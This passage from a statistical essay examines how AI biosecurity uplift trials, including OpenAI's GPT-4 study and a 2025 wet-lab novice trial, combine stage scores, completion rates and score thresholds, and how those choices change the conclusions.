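| 0 | 0.89 | 3.48 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 2.35 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.01 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.06 |

OpenAI's five tasks concerned different agents and processes, which should lower the correlation between stages, but each participant brought the same training, patience and search skills to all of them, which should raise it. If Footnote C refers to the experts and an alpha of 0.05, the experts' mean scores across the five tasks had a standard deviation below about 1.9. If single-stage scores had a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between stages must then have been below about 0.23. With a standard deviation of 2.5, it could have been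 as high as 0.44.

### Whose total was significant

The wording of footnote C fits either the experts' total or the total for all 100 participants. The Verge, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, reported that GPT-4 gave "all participants" a statistically significant advantage. That may be correct, but the footnote doesn't establish it. Extending the illustration to the students, with the same invented spread, shows how close the two candidates are:

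| Whose total accuracy | Mean gain | People per arm | *t* | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 25 | 2.35 | 0.012 |
| Students | 0.25 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Both cohorts | 0.57 | 50 | 2.13 | 0.018 |

Pooling doubles the number of people but slightly weakens the evidence here, because the students' small gain lowers the average gain. The last row assumes that experts are compared only with experts and students only with students. A plain t-test on all 100 people would treat any gap in ability between the cohorts as random variation, which would lower *t* further.

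Even if the experts' total was significant and the students' was not, the illustrative numbers would not be good evidence that GPT-4 helps experts more. The difference between the two gains is 0.63 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate) of 0.53, so a difference that large would often arise by chance.

Whether pooling is valid depends on its purpose. It is valid for testing the hypothesis that GPT-4 made no difference to anybody, because OpenAI randomised within each cohort. If neither version of the model had any effect, the pooled difference would be due to chance alone. A significant pooled difference would therefore show that at least one version helped at least one cohort.

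Treating the pooled gain of 0.57 as an estimate of "the effect of GPT-4" requires much stronger assumptions. The cohorts used different versions of GPT-4, so the average mixes two kinds of people and two products, with equal weights only because OpenAI recruited 50 people for each cohort. It estimates a single effect only if the gain would have been about the same for both combinations. It also does not measure the gain for students with the unrestricted model, a combination that the trial did not include and that a safety assessor would probably want to know about.

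*Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes*, a chapter of an online statistics text, distinguishes quantitative interactions, in which a treatment's effect differs between subgroups in size but not direction, from qualitative interactions, in which the direction differs too. An average over subgroups is a tolerable summary when the interaction is quantitative but misleading when it is qualitative. The Gail-Simon test checks for qualitative interactions. It squares each subgroup's *z*-score (its estimated effect divided by the standard error), adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects, and takes the smaller sum. OpenAI's two mean gains are both positive, so the smaller sum is zero and there is no sign that GPT-4 helped one cohort and hindered the other.

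### Marcus's coin flips

Marcus also offered an argument that doesn't require standard deviations. Among the experts, the group with GPT-4 did better in all five stages. He reasoned that if the model made no difference, each stage would be like a coin flip, and the chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32 (0.031), which is below 0.05.

The figure would apply if the five stages were independent, like separate coin tosses, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If randomization happened to put the abler experts in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead in every stage. The gaps between the arms are as strongly correlated across stages as individual experts' scores are.

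When the correlation between stages is one half, we can calculate the exact probability that all five gaps between the arms are positive. We draw six random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each stage and a sixth that all the stages share. The gap in each stage is that stage's number minus the shared one. Half of the variance of each gap comes from the shared number, so any two gaps have a correlation of one half. All five gaps are positive only when the shared number is the smallest of the six, which has a 1 in 6 chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 10. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it above 0.05.

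Marcus made the argument about how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10, not about their mean scores. These counts are probably less correlated between stages than the scores themselves, and the arms can also tie, so the true probability may have been closer to his 1 in 32. However, he applied the argument to the cohort with the more striking pattern after seeing the results for both. The argument also counts only which arm led at each stage, so a lead of one person counts as much as a lead of ten.

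The colleague who suggested an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) to Marcus also said it would almost certainly show "a massively significant main effect", because 9 of the 10 comparisons (five stages in two cohorts) showed differences in the same direction. Neither Marcus nor the colleague reports having run the analysis.

Nine out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, again because the stages within a cohort are not independent. If all ten comparisons were independent coin flips, the chance of at least nine favouring GPT-4 would be about 1 in 93. In the six-number model, the number of stages favouring GPT-4 within a cohort is equally likely to be anything from zero to five. Two cohorts then give 36 equally likely combinations, of which three add up to nine or ten, so the chance is 1 in 12.

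An ANCOVA might still find a clearer effect than a t-test, because it can adjust for a characteristic such as years of laboratory experience and remove the variation between people that the characteristic explains. A characteristic that had a correlation of 0.5 with total accuracy would explain a quarter of the variance. In the illustration, adjusting for it would raise the experts' *t* from 2.35 to about 2.7 and lower the p-value to about 0.005. For a p-value of 0.0005, the adjustment would have to explain more than half of the variance.

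OpenAI asked participants about their backgrounds but doesn't describe testing their ability before the trial. It found that earlier experience with language models had no effect on mean accuracy, which rules out one obvious variable for the adjustment. The colleague's prediction of a significant effect is plausible, and footnote C supports it for a simple total, but nothing in the published text supports "massively".

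### What a total can hide

A total score works best when the model helps a little at every stage. The next table uses the same invented spread and correlation to compare three patterns of gains. The total is tested at an alpha of 0.05, and each stage at 0.01, the Bonferroni-corrected alpha for five tests.

| Observed gain in the five stages | P-value for the total | Smallest p-value for a stage | Which test passes |
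|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 in every stage | 0.012 | 0.06 | The total |
| 2 in one stage, 0 in the others | 0.15 | 0.0005 | One stage |
| 1.5 in two stages, −1.5 in two, 0 in one | 0.50 | 0.005 | Two stages |

In the second row, four stages with no effect dilute a large gain in the fifth. Separate tests would detect that gain even when corrected for a family of 50 tests, while the total would miss it even without correction. With these numbers, the total needs a combined gain of about 3.1 points across the five stages to reach significance, while a separate test needs about 1.4 points in one stage. A gain spread evenly across stages is therefore easier to detect with the total only if it covers three or more stages.

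Cancellation, as in the third row, could happen in practice. A model might give a good answer in one stage and a confident wrong one in another, and the wrong answer would lose many points under OpenAI's rule against giving credit for steps after an early mistake. A total of zero would then be accurate as an average but would describe the model's effects poorly. A significant total has a similar limitation, since a gain of 4.4 points in formulation alone would give the same total as a gain of 0.88 in every stage, even though the two would be very different for a would-be attacker.

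Researchers should therefore test the total score if they expect a chatbot to help with research in general. If they fear that it removes one particular obstacle, they should test the stage where that obstacle occurs, preferably choosing the stage before they see the scores.

### Global tests

Medical statisticians have long faced the same choice, because many diseases affect patients in several ways at once. *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* (Ristl, 2019) describes two ways to get a single overall test. Researchers can combine the endpoints into one score for each patient and test that score, or compute a statistic for each endpoint and combine the statistics. OpenAI's total accuracy is an example of the first approach.

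O'Brien compared several such tests in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984). The simplest, his ordinary least squares test, divides each endpoint by its standard deviation and adds the results with equal weight. If all five stages have the same spread, this is equivalent to a t-test on the total. If one task's scores range across the whole scale and another's cluster around 3, a raw total depends mostly on the first task, and O'Brien's scaling corrects that. A second version, based on generalised least squares, also accounts for correlations between endpoints and gives less weight to those that largely duplicate others.

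O'Brien's rank-sum test uses ranks instead of raw scores. For each stage, the researcher ranks all participants from both arms together, then adds up each person's five ranks and compares these sums between the arms. O'Brien recommended this version for general use because it had relatively good power in all his simulations and kept the false-positive rate accurate. It would suit rubric scores, where the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. OpenAI used ranks, but in a separate test for each comparison, so it lost the advantage of combining the ranks.

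All three of these tests have the most power when one arm is better on every endpoint. Hotelling's *T*², an older test that O'Brien included in the comparison, is sensitive to differences between the arms in any direction. It could detect the cancelling pattern in the third row above, but it is less likely than the other three to detect a modest gain across all five stages.

A significant global test also does not show which stages improved. In *Procedures for Two-Sample Comparisons with Multiple Endpoints Controlling the Experimentwise Error Rate*, Lehmacher and colleagues point out that clinicians want to know which endpoints caused the difference, and they propose closed testing to identify them. The researcher applies a global test to all five stages, then to every set of four, three and two, and finally to each stage alone. A stage counts as improved only if the test of every set that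 contains it is significant at 0.05.

No further correction is necessary. Consider the set of all stages in which the model truly has no effect. To name any of those stages wrongly, the researcher must first get a significant result for that whole set, and the chance of that is at most 5%. (Holm's method is the special case in which each set gets a Bonferroni test.)

But closed testing has the same weakness as the global test it starts from. With a gain of 0.88 in every stage, the five-stage total is significant, but no individual stage can be declared significant because none is significant on its own. With a gain of 2 points in one stage, an equal-weight total is not significant, so the procedure stops at the first step and never tests that stage, even though its own p-value is 0.0005. Starting from Bonferroni instead would detect the single-stage gain but miss the even one, so researchers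 still have to decide which pattern they most want to detect.

### Partial pooling

A multilevel model avoids the choice between one test and several by estimating all the stage effects together. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) describes this approach, called partial pooling, as a compromise between two extremes. One is complete pooling, which assumes that the effect is the same at every stage, as when a study reports only an average. The other is no pooling, which estimates each effect only from its own data, as when a study tests each stage separately. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the estimate is noisy or the effects seem to differ little from one another.

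In the simplest version, the estimate for stage *j* is

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \frac{\mu/\sigma_\theta^2 + \bar{y}_j/\sigma_y^2}{1/\sigma_\theta^2 + 1/\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_j$ is the observed gain in that stage, $\sigma_y$ is its standard error, μ is the average gain over all stages and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the true gains between stages. In the running illustration, the average is 0.88 and the standard error for one stage is 0.57. Suppose the true gains vary between stages with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observed gain of 2 points then becomes an estimate of about 1.4, and an observed gain of zero becomes about 0.5. A Bonferroni correction would leave the 2 and the zero where they are and widen the margins of error around them.

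Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with coaching programmes for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at eight schools. The separate estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. After partial pooling, they ranged from a gain of 5 points to a gain of 11. The researchers then simulated similar programmes whose true effects differed only slightly. Without any correction, 7% of pairwise comparisons between schools were significant, and more than a third of those ranked the wrong school higher. With the multilevel model, only 0.5% were significant, and about one in nine of those was wrong.

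Partial pooling can give less cautious results than a correction would. Gelman and colleagues also reanalysed an eight-site trial of an early-childhood programme for premature and low-birthweight babies. The effect was significant at seven sites without a correction and at five with Bonferroni. When they split each site's children into two groups by birthweight, four of the Bonferroni-adjusted intervals included zero, while none of the multilevel intervals came close to it. The sites had similar results, so each one added to the evidence for the others.

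The model is harder to justify for an uplift trial because it assumes that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has reason beforehand to expect one to be larger than another. This is easy to accept for eight sites running the same programme, but Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that a set of different outcomes needs "a bigger methodological and conceptual jump". Accuracy in ideation and accuracy in formulation are at least the same kind of measurement, and the model can include a predictor for stages where experts expect a chatbot to be more useful. Putting all 50 of OpenAI's probable comparisons into one exchangeable group would make little sense, since accuracy, minutes spent and self-rated difficulty have no common effect to shrink towards. The model would also need a term for each participant. Otherwise, if one group happened to include more able people, the model would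 treat their better results across the five stages as five independent pieces of evidence.

Five stages also give little information about how much effects vary between stages, so the answer would depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman himself states that his argument requires the prior distribution and the model of the data to be correct. In a blog post quoted in *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), he notes the irony that, after writing a paper on why one usually need not worry about multiple comparisons, he now spends "lots of time worrying" about them. His later worry is about researchers who choose one analysis after seeing the data, and a multilevel model cannot fix that if it includes only the comparisons they chose.

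OpenAI could reasonably have used total accuracy scores to test whether GPT-4 helps, and partially pooled estimates to assess at which stages it helps. Researchers have since used a pooled model in a wet-lab trial, where participants did physical laboratory work.

### A pooled result from 2026

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a study in which pooling gave a much clearer result. They gave novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest one. Some participants had only the internet, and others could also use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

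The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered questions from six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in general ability, which averaging over stages cannot do. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding tasks from the remaining two benchmarks, typically one task each, and each person stayed in a single arm.

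Zhang and colleagues pool everything and report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The paper gives average accuracy as about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, so the ratio of the accuracies is only about 3.4. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

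The two measures nearly agree when correct answers are rare and separate as they become common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have these effects at different starting points:

| Accuracy without a model | Accuracy with a model | Times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

Odds ratios suit pooled models because one ratio can apply to both hard and easy questions without predicting an accuracy above 100%. However, an odds ratio is not a multiple of accuracy. Starting from 5% accuracy, the odds-ratio interval from 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27% with the AI models, or roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline, so the uplift is large on either measure.

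Novices with models also did better than those without on seven of the eight individual benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, their mean score was 0.277 against 0.051. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it was 0.413 against 0.104. These aren't seven independent confirmations, though, because the same ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight benchmarks. Those six also contained 206 of the study's 210 tasks, so a pooled score that weighted tasks equally would depend almost entirely on them.

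The exception was Long-Form Virology, a single project in six parts, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those with only the internet scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues describe these scores as statistically similar, but the total score hides differences between the parts. The two groups scored the same on Part 1, the model group did significantly better on Part 4, and the internet-only group did better on Parts 2, 3 and 5.

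These results don't rule out that models help with long virology projects. The researchers gave every participant the key published paper, so they didn't have to search the literature for it, and this probably left the models less to contribute. The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions, so they scored Part 6 on seven criteria instead of ten. Only about 15 people attempted the project, seven or eight in each arm, so one or two unusually able participants could have produced the lead on Part 4 or the deficit in the total.

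## Average performance across stages or completion of the whole chain

An average lets a good result in one stage make up for a bad one in another. But in a real biological project, somebody who can't get past a necessary stage has failed, however well the other stages went. Completion, the share of participants who succeed at every stage, reflects this.

Suppose a project has five stages. People with only the internet have a 50% chance of success at each, and a model raises this to 60%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is the product of the separate chances:

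$$0.5^5 = 0.031 \qquad\qquad 0.6^5 = 0.078$$

The average success rate rises by 10 percentage points. The completion rate rises by less than 5 points, from 3.1% to 7.8%, but 2.5 times as many people finish. A developer could truthfully say that the model makes people a fifth more successful at each stage or that it more than doubles the number who finish.

The larger ratio is also much harder to detect. For a one-sided test at an alpha of 0.05 with 80% power, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

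$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \,(v_0 + v_1)}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference between the arms and *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the variances of one person's result in each arm. For completion, the variances are 0.030 and 0.072 and the difference is 0.047, so the trial needs about 290 people per arm. For each person's average over five stages, the variances are 0.050 and 0.048 and the difference is 0.10, so about 60 people per arm are enough. In the larger trial, only about 9 people in the internet-only arm and 23 in the model arm would finish, and the verdict would depend on those few. In the smaller trial, every participant contributes five results.

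These figures change if the same people tend to succeed at every stage. In the middle row below, participants' ability follows a beta distribution and varies enough that success at any two stages has a correlation of 0.3.

| Correlation between stages | Completion without the model | Completion with it | Ratio | People per arm, completion | People per arm, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 290 | 60 |
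| 0.3 | 15% | 24% | 1.6 | 250 | 130 |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 300 | 300 |

If success is perfectly correlated across stages, anyone who passes one stage passes them all, so average performance equals the completion rate. Converting a gain in average performance into a gain in completion therefore requires knowing how success is distributed among people.

How much a gain in average performance raises completion also depends on which stage improves. If people succeed 90% of the time in four independent stages and 10% of the time in the fifth, 6.6% of them complete the project. Raising the weak stage to 20% doubles completion to 13.1%, while raising one of the strong stages to 100% only brings it to 7.3%. The average success rate across stages rises from 74% to 76% in both cases.

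### Step-gated scoring in OpenAI's trial

OpenAI's accuracy scores combine the two approaches. They work like an average across stages but are partly all-or-nothing within a stage, because participants who missed an early step lost the credit for later ones. OpenAI applied this rule within each "particular category" of the rubric, which may have covered only part of a task, so a participant who missed one early step did not necessarily lose the whole score.

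This scoring discards information, as Walsh objected. In a task with ten steps worth a point each, someone who misses only the second step scores 1 under strict gating, the same as someone who knows only the first. Walsh suggested that researchers look for patterns in where and why participants failed, which could also help identify ways to prevent misuse.

Gating also affects the statistics. Suppose that participants get each of the ten steps right with a probability of 80% without a model and 90% with one, independently of the other steps:

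| | Mean score without the model | Mean score with it | Standardised effect (d) | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct step counts | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.89 | 16 |
| Nothing counts after the first miss | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.65 | 30 |

Gating more than doubles the gain in points, but it increases the spread of scores by a larger factor, so the trial needs about twice as many participants. OpenAI's trial had 25 participants per arm.

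A good argument for gating is that a missing early step would stop the work. But gating suits a single written answer less well than laboratory work, where someone who gets stuck can look for the mistake and try again. A partner might also supply the missing step, which would make the nine correct steps valuable.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on laboratory protocols, has a similar limitation. Its simulator reports the first error that blocks an experiment, so the results may not show whether the later steps would have worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording every step separately, which still lets them calculate a gated score.

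Other developers have chosen an additive rubric. In its trial of Beam, Reflection had an expert mark 14 indicators in each plan as pass or fail and weighted them by their importance to overall success. A plan that fails an indispensable indicator loses only that indicator's weight under such a rubric, so if the weight were 15%, a plan that could not work might still score 85%.

OpenAI's trial can't provide an end-to-end result because its five tasks involved different biological agents. Counting the participants who did well in all five would measure all-round ability rather than completion of a project. That count would also be close to zero if doing well meant scoring 10, the only score OpenAI regards as successful execution, because very few participants scored 9 or 10 in any task except ideation.

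### One laboratory trial, several verdicts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that measured completion in a physical laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which arm they were in.

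Participants worked alone, with objectives but no protocols, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The materials were harmless or low-risk, and included a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

Participants handed in physical samples instead of written plans for experts to grade. Staff who didn't know which arm a sample came from tested it against fixed criteria, such as the proportion of cells still alive. This avoids the risk in expert scoring that graders will disagree about how good an answer sounds or guess the arm from its style, but researchers still have to choose how to combine the results.

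The primary endpoint, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that failing any one of them would mean failing to construct a virus. The results for all 153 participants were:

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
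|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The model arm did better than the internet-only arm on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the primary endpoint, completion of the core tasks. Only nine people completed them, five with the internet alone and four with models. If two more people in the model arm had done so, its completion rate would have been higher, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The trial had too little power to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

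Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the separate success rates is valid only if the tasks were independent, and the results show that they were not. The product is 1.2% for the internet-only arm and 2.0% for the model arm, or about one person in each. The actual rates of completing all three tasks were much higher because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. This was partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

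Multiplying the rates would reverse the result, giving the model arm a lead of about 1.6 to 1. This is because everyone who completed the core tasks must have produced virus, and a smaller share of the people who did so in the model arm also succeeded at cloning (4 of 14, compared with 5 of 9 in the internet-only arm). These counts are too small to show that models made it harder to combine the two skills, but they do show how an arm can lead in two of three necessary tasks and still have fewer people who finish.

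The p-value for cell culture was 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold, and one more success in the model arm would have lowered it to about 0.04. Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who met their attendance criterion, normally at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct the individual tasks for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would have lowered alpha to 0.0125, and neither cell culture result would have been significant.

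The analysis of regular attenders estimates how much models help people who persist, which is a slightly different question. It is also less reliable, because randomisation makes the arms comparable at the start, but access to a model might influence who keeps coming. The two arms lost almost the same number of people, 12 and 13, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the remaining groups were alike.

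Among all participants, those in the model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, a significant difference (p = 0.02). However, models did not significantly affect how many people had succeeded by the end.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a partially pooled model to all five tasks, with a term for each participant's skill. Under this model, AI access would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

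For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the observed ratio depends on nine people, while the pooled model also uses data from the dozens who passed one or two tasks. Pooling is reasonable if help with separate tasks carries over to completing all of them, but the count of completers was supposed to test whether it does. The interval for the core sequence, from 0.69 to 2.35, includes both a moderate hindrance and a doubling.

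**Separate steps.** The most favourable result for the models comes from dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps and counting how many people reached each one. The model arm led at 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

The steps within a task are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so an arm in which more people start a task will tend to lead at every later step too. If the 22 steps were independent and each arm were equally likely to lead at each one, the AI arm would lead in at least 21 about once in 180,000 studies. Hong and colleagues accounted for the dependence by modelling the furthest step each person reached in each task. The probability that AI access helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is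 fairly consistent evidence of help, though much weaker than a lead in 21 of 22 independent steps would be.

The count also depends on how a step is defined. For virus production, the researchers had registered an intermediate milestone of more than 25% on an efficiency measure, and ten people in each arm reached it. The step-by-step analysis used a 5% cut-off for the same measure, and the model arm led on that step.

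*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the cloning task by comparing the original coding with participants' laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as requesting the correct ones, but many had requested wrong DNA fragments along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

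This changes which step appears to have stopped participants. Under the original coding, 56 people had the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) made a correct product, which suggests that novices mainly lacked practical skill. Under the new coding, only 29 people had the right materials and 12 of them (41%) made a correct product, so choosing the fragments had been a major obstacle. That choice requires no laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models often gave wrong advice about it, making consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

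If all 60 people had chosen the right fragments and then succeeded at the same rate as the 33 who actually did, about 22 would have completed cloning, or 28% of the arm instead of 16%. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who chose wrongly may also have been less able at the bench. Still, it shows that fixing one weak step could change completion far more than it would change an average over 22 steps. The reanalysis of this step covered only the model arm, so it can't show whether that arm would still lead on this step under the new coding.

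The primary endpoint in Hong and colleagues' trial required participants to pass three related tests, one of which was a condition for attempting another. Even this endpoint does not measure completion of a fully connected chain. The trial separated the workflow into distinct tasks and provided materials for virus production, so participants did not have to use what they had made in the cloning task. They also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The endpoint is closer to a real project than OpenAI's five tasks about five different agents, but people who passed all three tests might still have failed to carry out a whole project.

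Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that AI showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on end-to-end success. Both statements are accurate. The evidence that AI gave some help at individual steps is moderately good, but the result for end-to-end success is compatible with the same amount of help, more help, or none.

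### Which measure fits which threat

Completion of the whole chain is a suitable measure when the threat is a lone actor, who has to carry out every stage. If a model greatly improves that person's performance on four stages but leaves the fifth impossible, their average score rises but they still cannot produce a weapon. OpenAI tested individuals partly because individuals have carried out biological attacks in the past and can be hard to identify.

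A deadline makes completion a less exact measure, even of this threat, because a determined person might continue beyond the laboratory trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. If so, progress through the steps is evidence about eventual completion that the count of nine people doesn't provide. The argument is plausible if people can overcome the obstacles with practice, but less so if everyone gets stuck at the same point.

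The calculation is different for a group because one member can succeed at a stage where another fails. In the five-stage example, suppose three people work together, each succeeds or fails independently, and the group passes a stage if at least one of them succeeds. At 50% per person, the group has an 87.5% chance of passing a stage and a 51% chance of completing all five. At 60% per person, these rise to 93.6% and 72%. The model multiplies the group's chance of completion by 1.4, compared with 2.5 for a lone actor, but adds 21 percentage points instead of 5.

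However, real groups don't recruit at random. A group of trained biologists might already be able to do four stages but lack the skill for a fifth. The relevant measure is then uplift in that stage among people who have the group's other skills. Neither an average nor the completion rate of novices would show this uplift, and step-gated scoring could hide it if the group already knew the stage's early steps.

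There is little evidence on teams. Walsh contrasts OpenAI's study of individuals with a trial by RAND, a policy research organisation, in which 15 teams of three wrote plans. RAND later added a team with extensive experience of language models, and that team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to a model. The comparison rests on one unusual team, but it supports the view that results for individuals don't straightforwardly apply to groups.

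A rise in completion also does not translate directly into a rise in risk, even for novices. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Before the results were known, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the model arm to complete the core tasks. The survey also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people completed the tasks with models and 5% without.

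When respondents assumed a fivefold uplift in completion, their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that informed people see laboratory completion as only one part of the threat.

METR's post points to a harder case, in which AI helps teams of experts design something new. Researchers could define completion in the laboratory trial because its tasks followed established procedures with known end points. Success is harder to define in advance for novel research, so a study may have to rely on experts to judge how promising a team's plan is.

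## Average plan, best plan, and share of plans above a threshold

After experts score every plan, researchers need a number that describes each arm as a whole. Comparing the arms' mean scores shows how much the model helped a typical participant. The best plan's score shows the most that anyone in the arm achieved. The share of plans at or above a score threshold is the proportion of participants who reached a level that the researchers find worrying.

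These summaries can disagree even about which arm did better, as in this hypothetical trial with ten plans per arm:

| | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores out of 10 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Best plan | 9 | 7 |
| Plans scoring 7 or more | 2 | 3 |
| Plans scoring 8 or more | 1 | 0 |

The model arm has the higher mean because it has no very weak plans, but the internet-only arm has the best plan. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 changes which arm has more plans above it.

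### OpenAI's count of high scores

To judge whether the mean gains in its 2024 trial mattered in practice, OpenAI counted how many people in each arm scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. It did this separately for each stage and cohort. OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 deserved concern even if they fell short of successful execution. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it in almost every comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

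Each comparison gives a table with four counts: passes and fails, with and without GPT-4. When passes are rare, tests based on the bell curve become unreliable, so researchers use exact tests, which add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one. The best known, Fisher's exact test, takes the total number of passes as given and calculates how often random assignment would put so many of them in one arm. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which lets the total vary. It assumes that both arms have the same unknown pass rate, calculates a p-value for every possible rate and reports the largest. In small trials Barnard's test usually has more power than Fisher's, so the choice did not make a significant result harder to reach.

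To get a result across all stages, OpenAI also converted each participant's five accuracy scores into passes and fails and counted the passes, from 0 to 5. It compared the arms' counts with a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test, then repeated the analysis with pass thresholds of 7, 9 and 10.

The thresholds of 9 and 10 were uninformative because so few people scored that high. The results were similar at 7 and 8. Experts with GPT-4 passed more often, but the increase was not statistically significant in any single stage or in the total count. OpenAI described the effect sizes for the total count as "moderately large".

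This combination is slightly puzzling. By a common convention, a standardised effect of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With 25 people per arm, an effect of 0.47 is significant in a one-sided t-test at 0.05, so a moderately large effect should have been significant unless OpenAI used a two-sided test, which requires 0.57, or compared the result with a corrected alpha. If it used a corrected alpha, the count of high scores is open to the same objection as the mean scores, that the correction determined whether the result was significant.

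Testing several thresholds was good practice here. OpenAI reported no significant result at any of them, so its conclusion did not depend on choosing 8 instead of 7, and OpenAI could not have picked a threshold that was significant only by chance.

### What is lost by scoring pass or fail

A threshold of 8 treats a 7 like a 1 and an 8 like a 10. Discarding these differences has a cost in participants. If scores follow a bell curve and the model raises all of them by the same small amount, the information in a count of passes, as a fraction of the information in the mean, is

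$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the share of plans at or above the threshold, *z* is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The further out the threshold, the less the count can detect:

| Share of plans that pass | Information kept | Participants needed, compared with testing the mean |
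|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times as many |
| 4% | 19% | 5.2 times as many |

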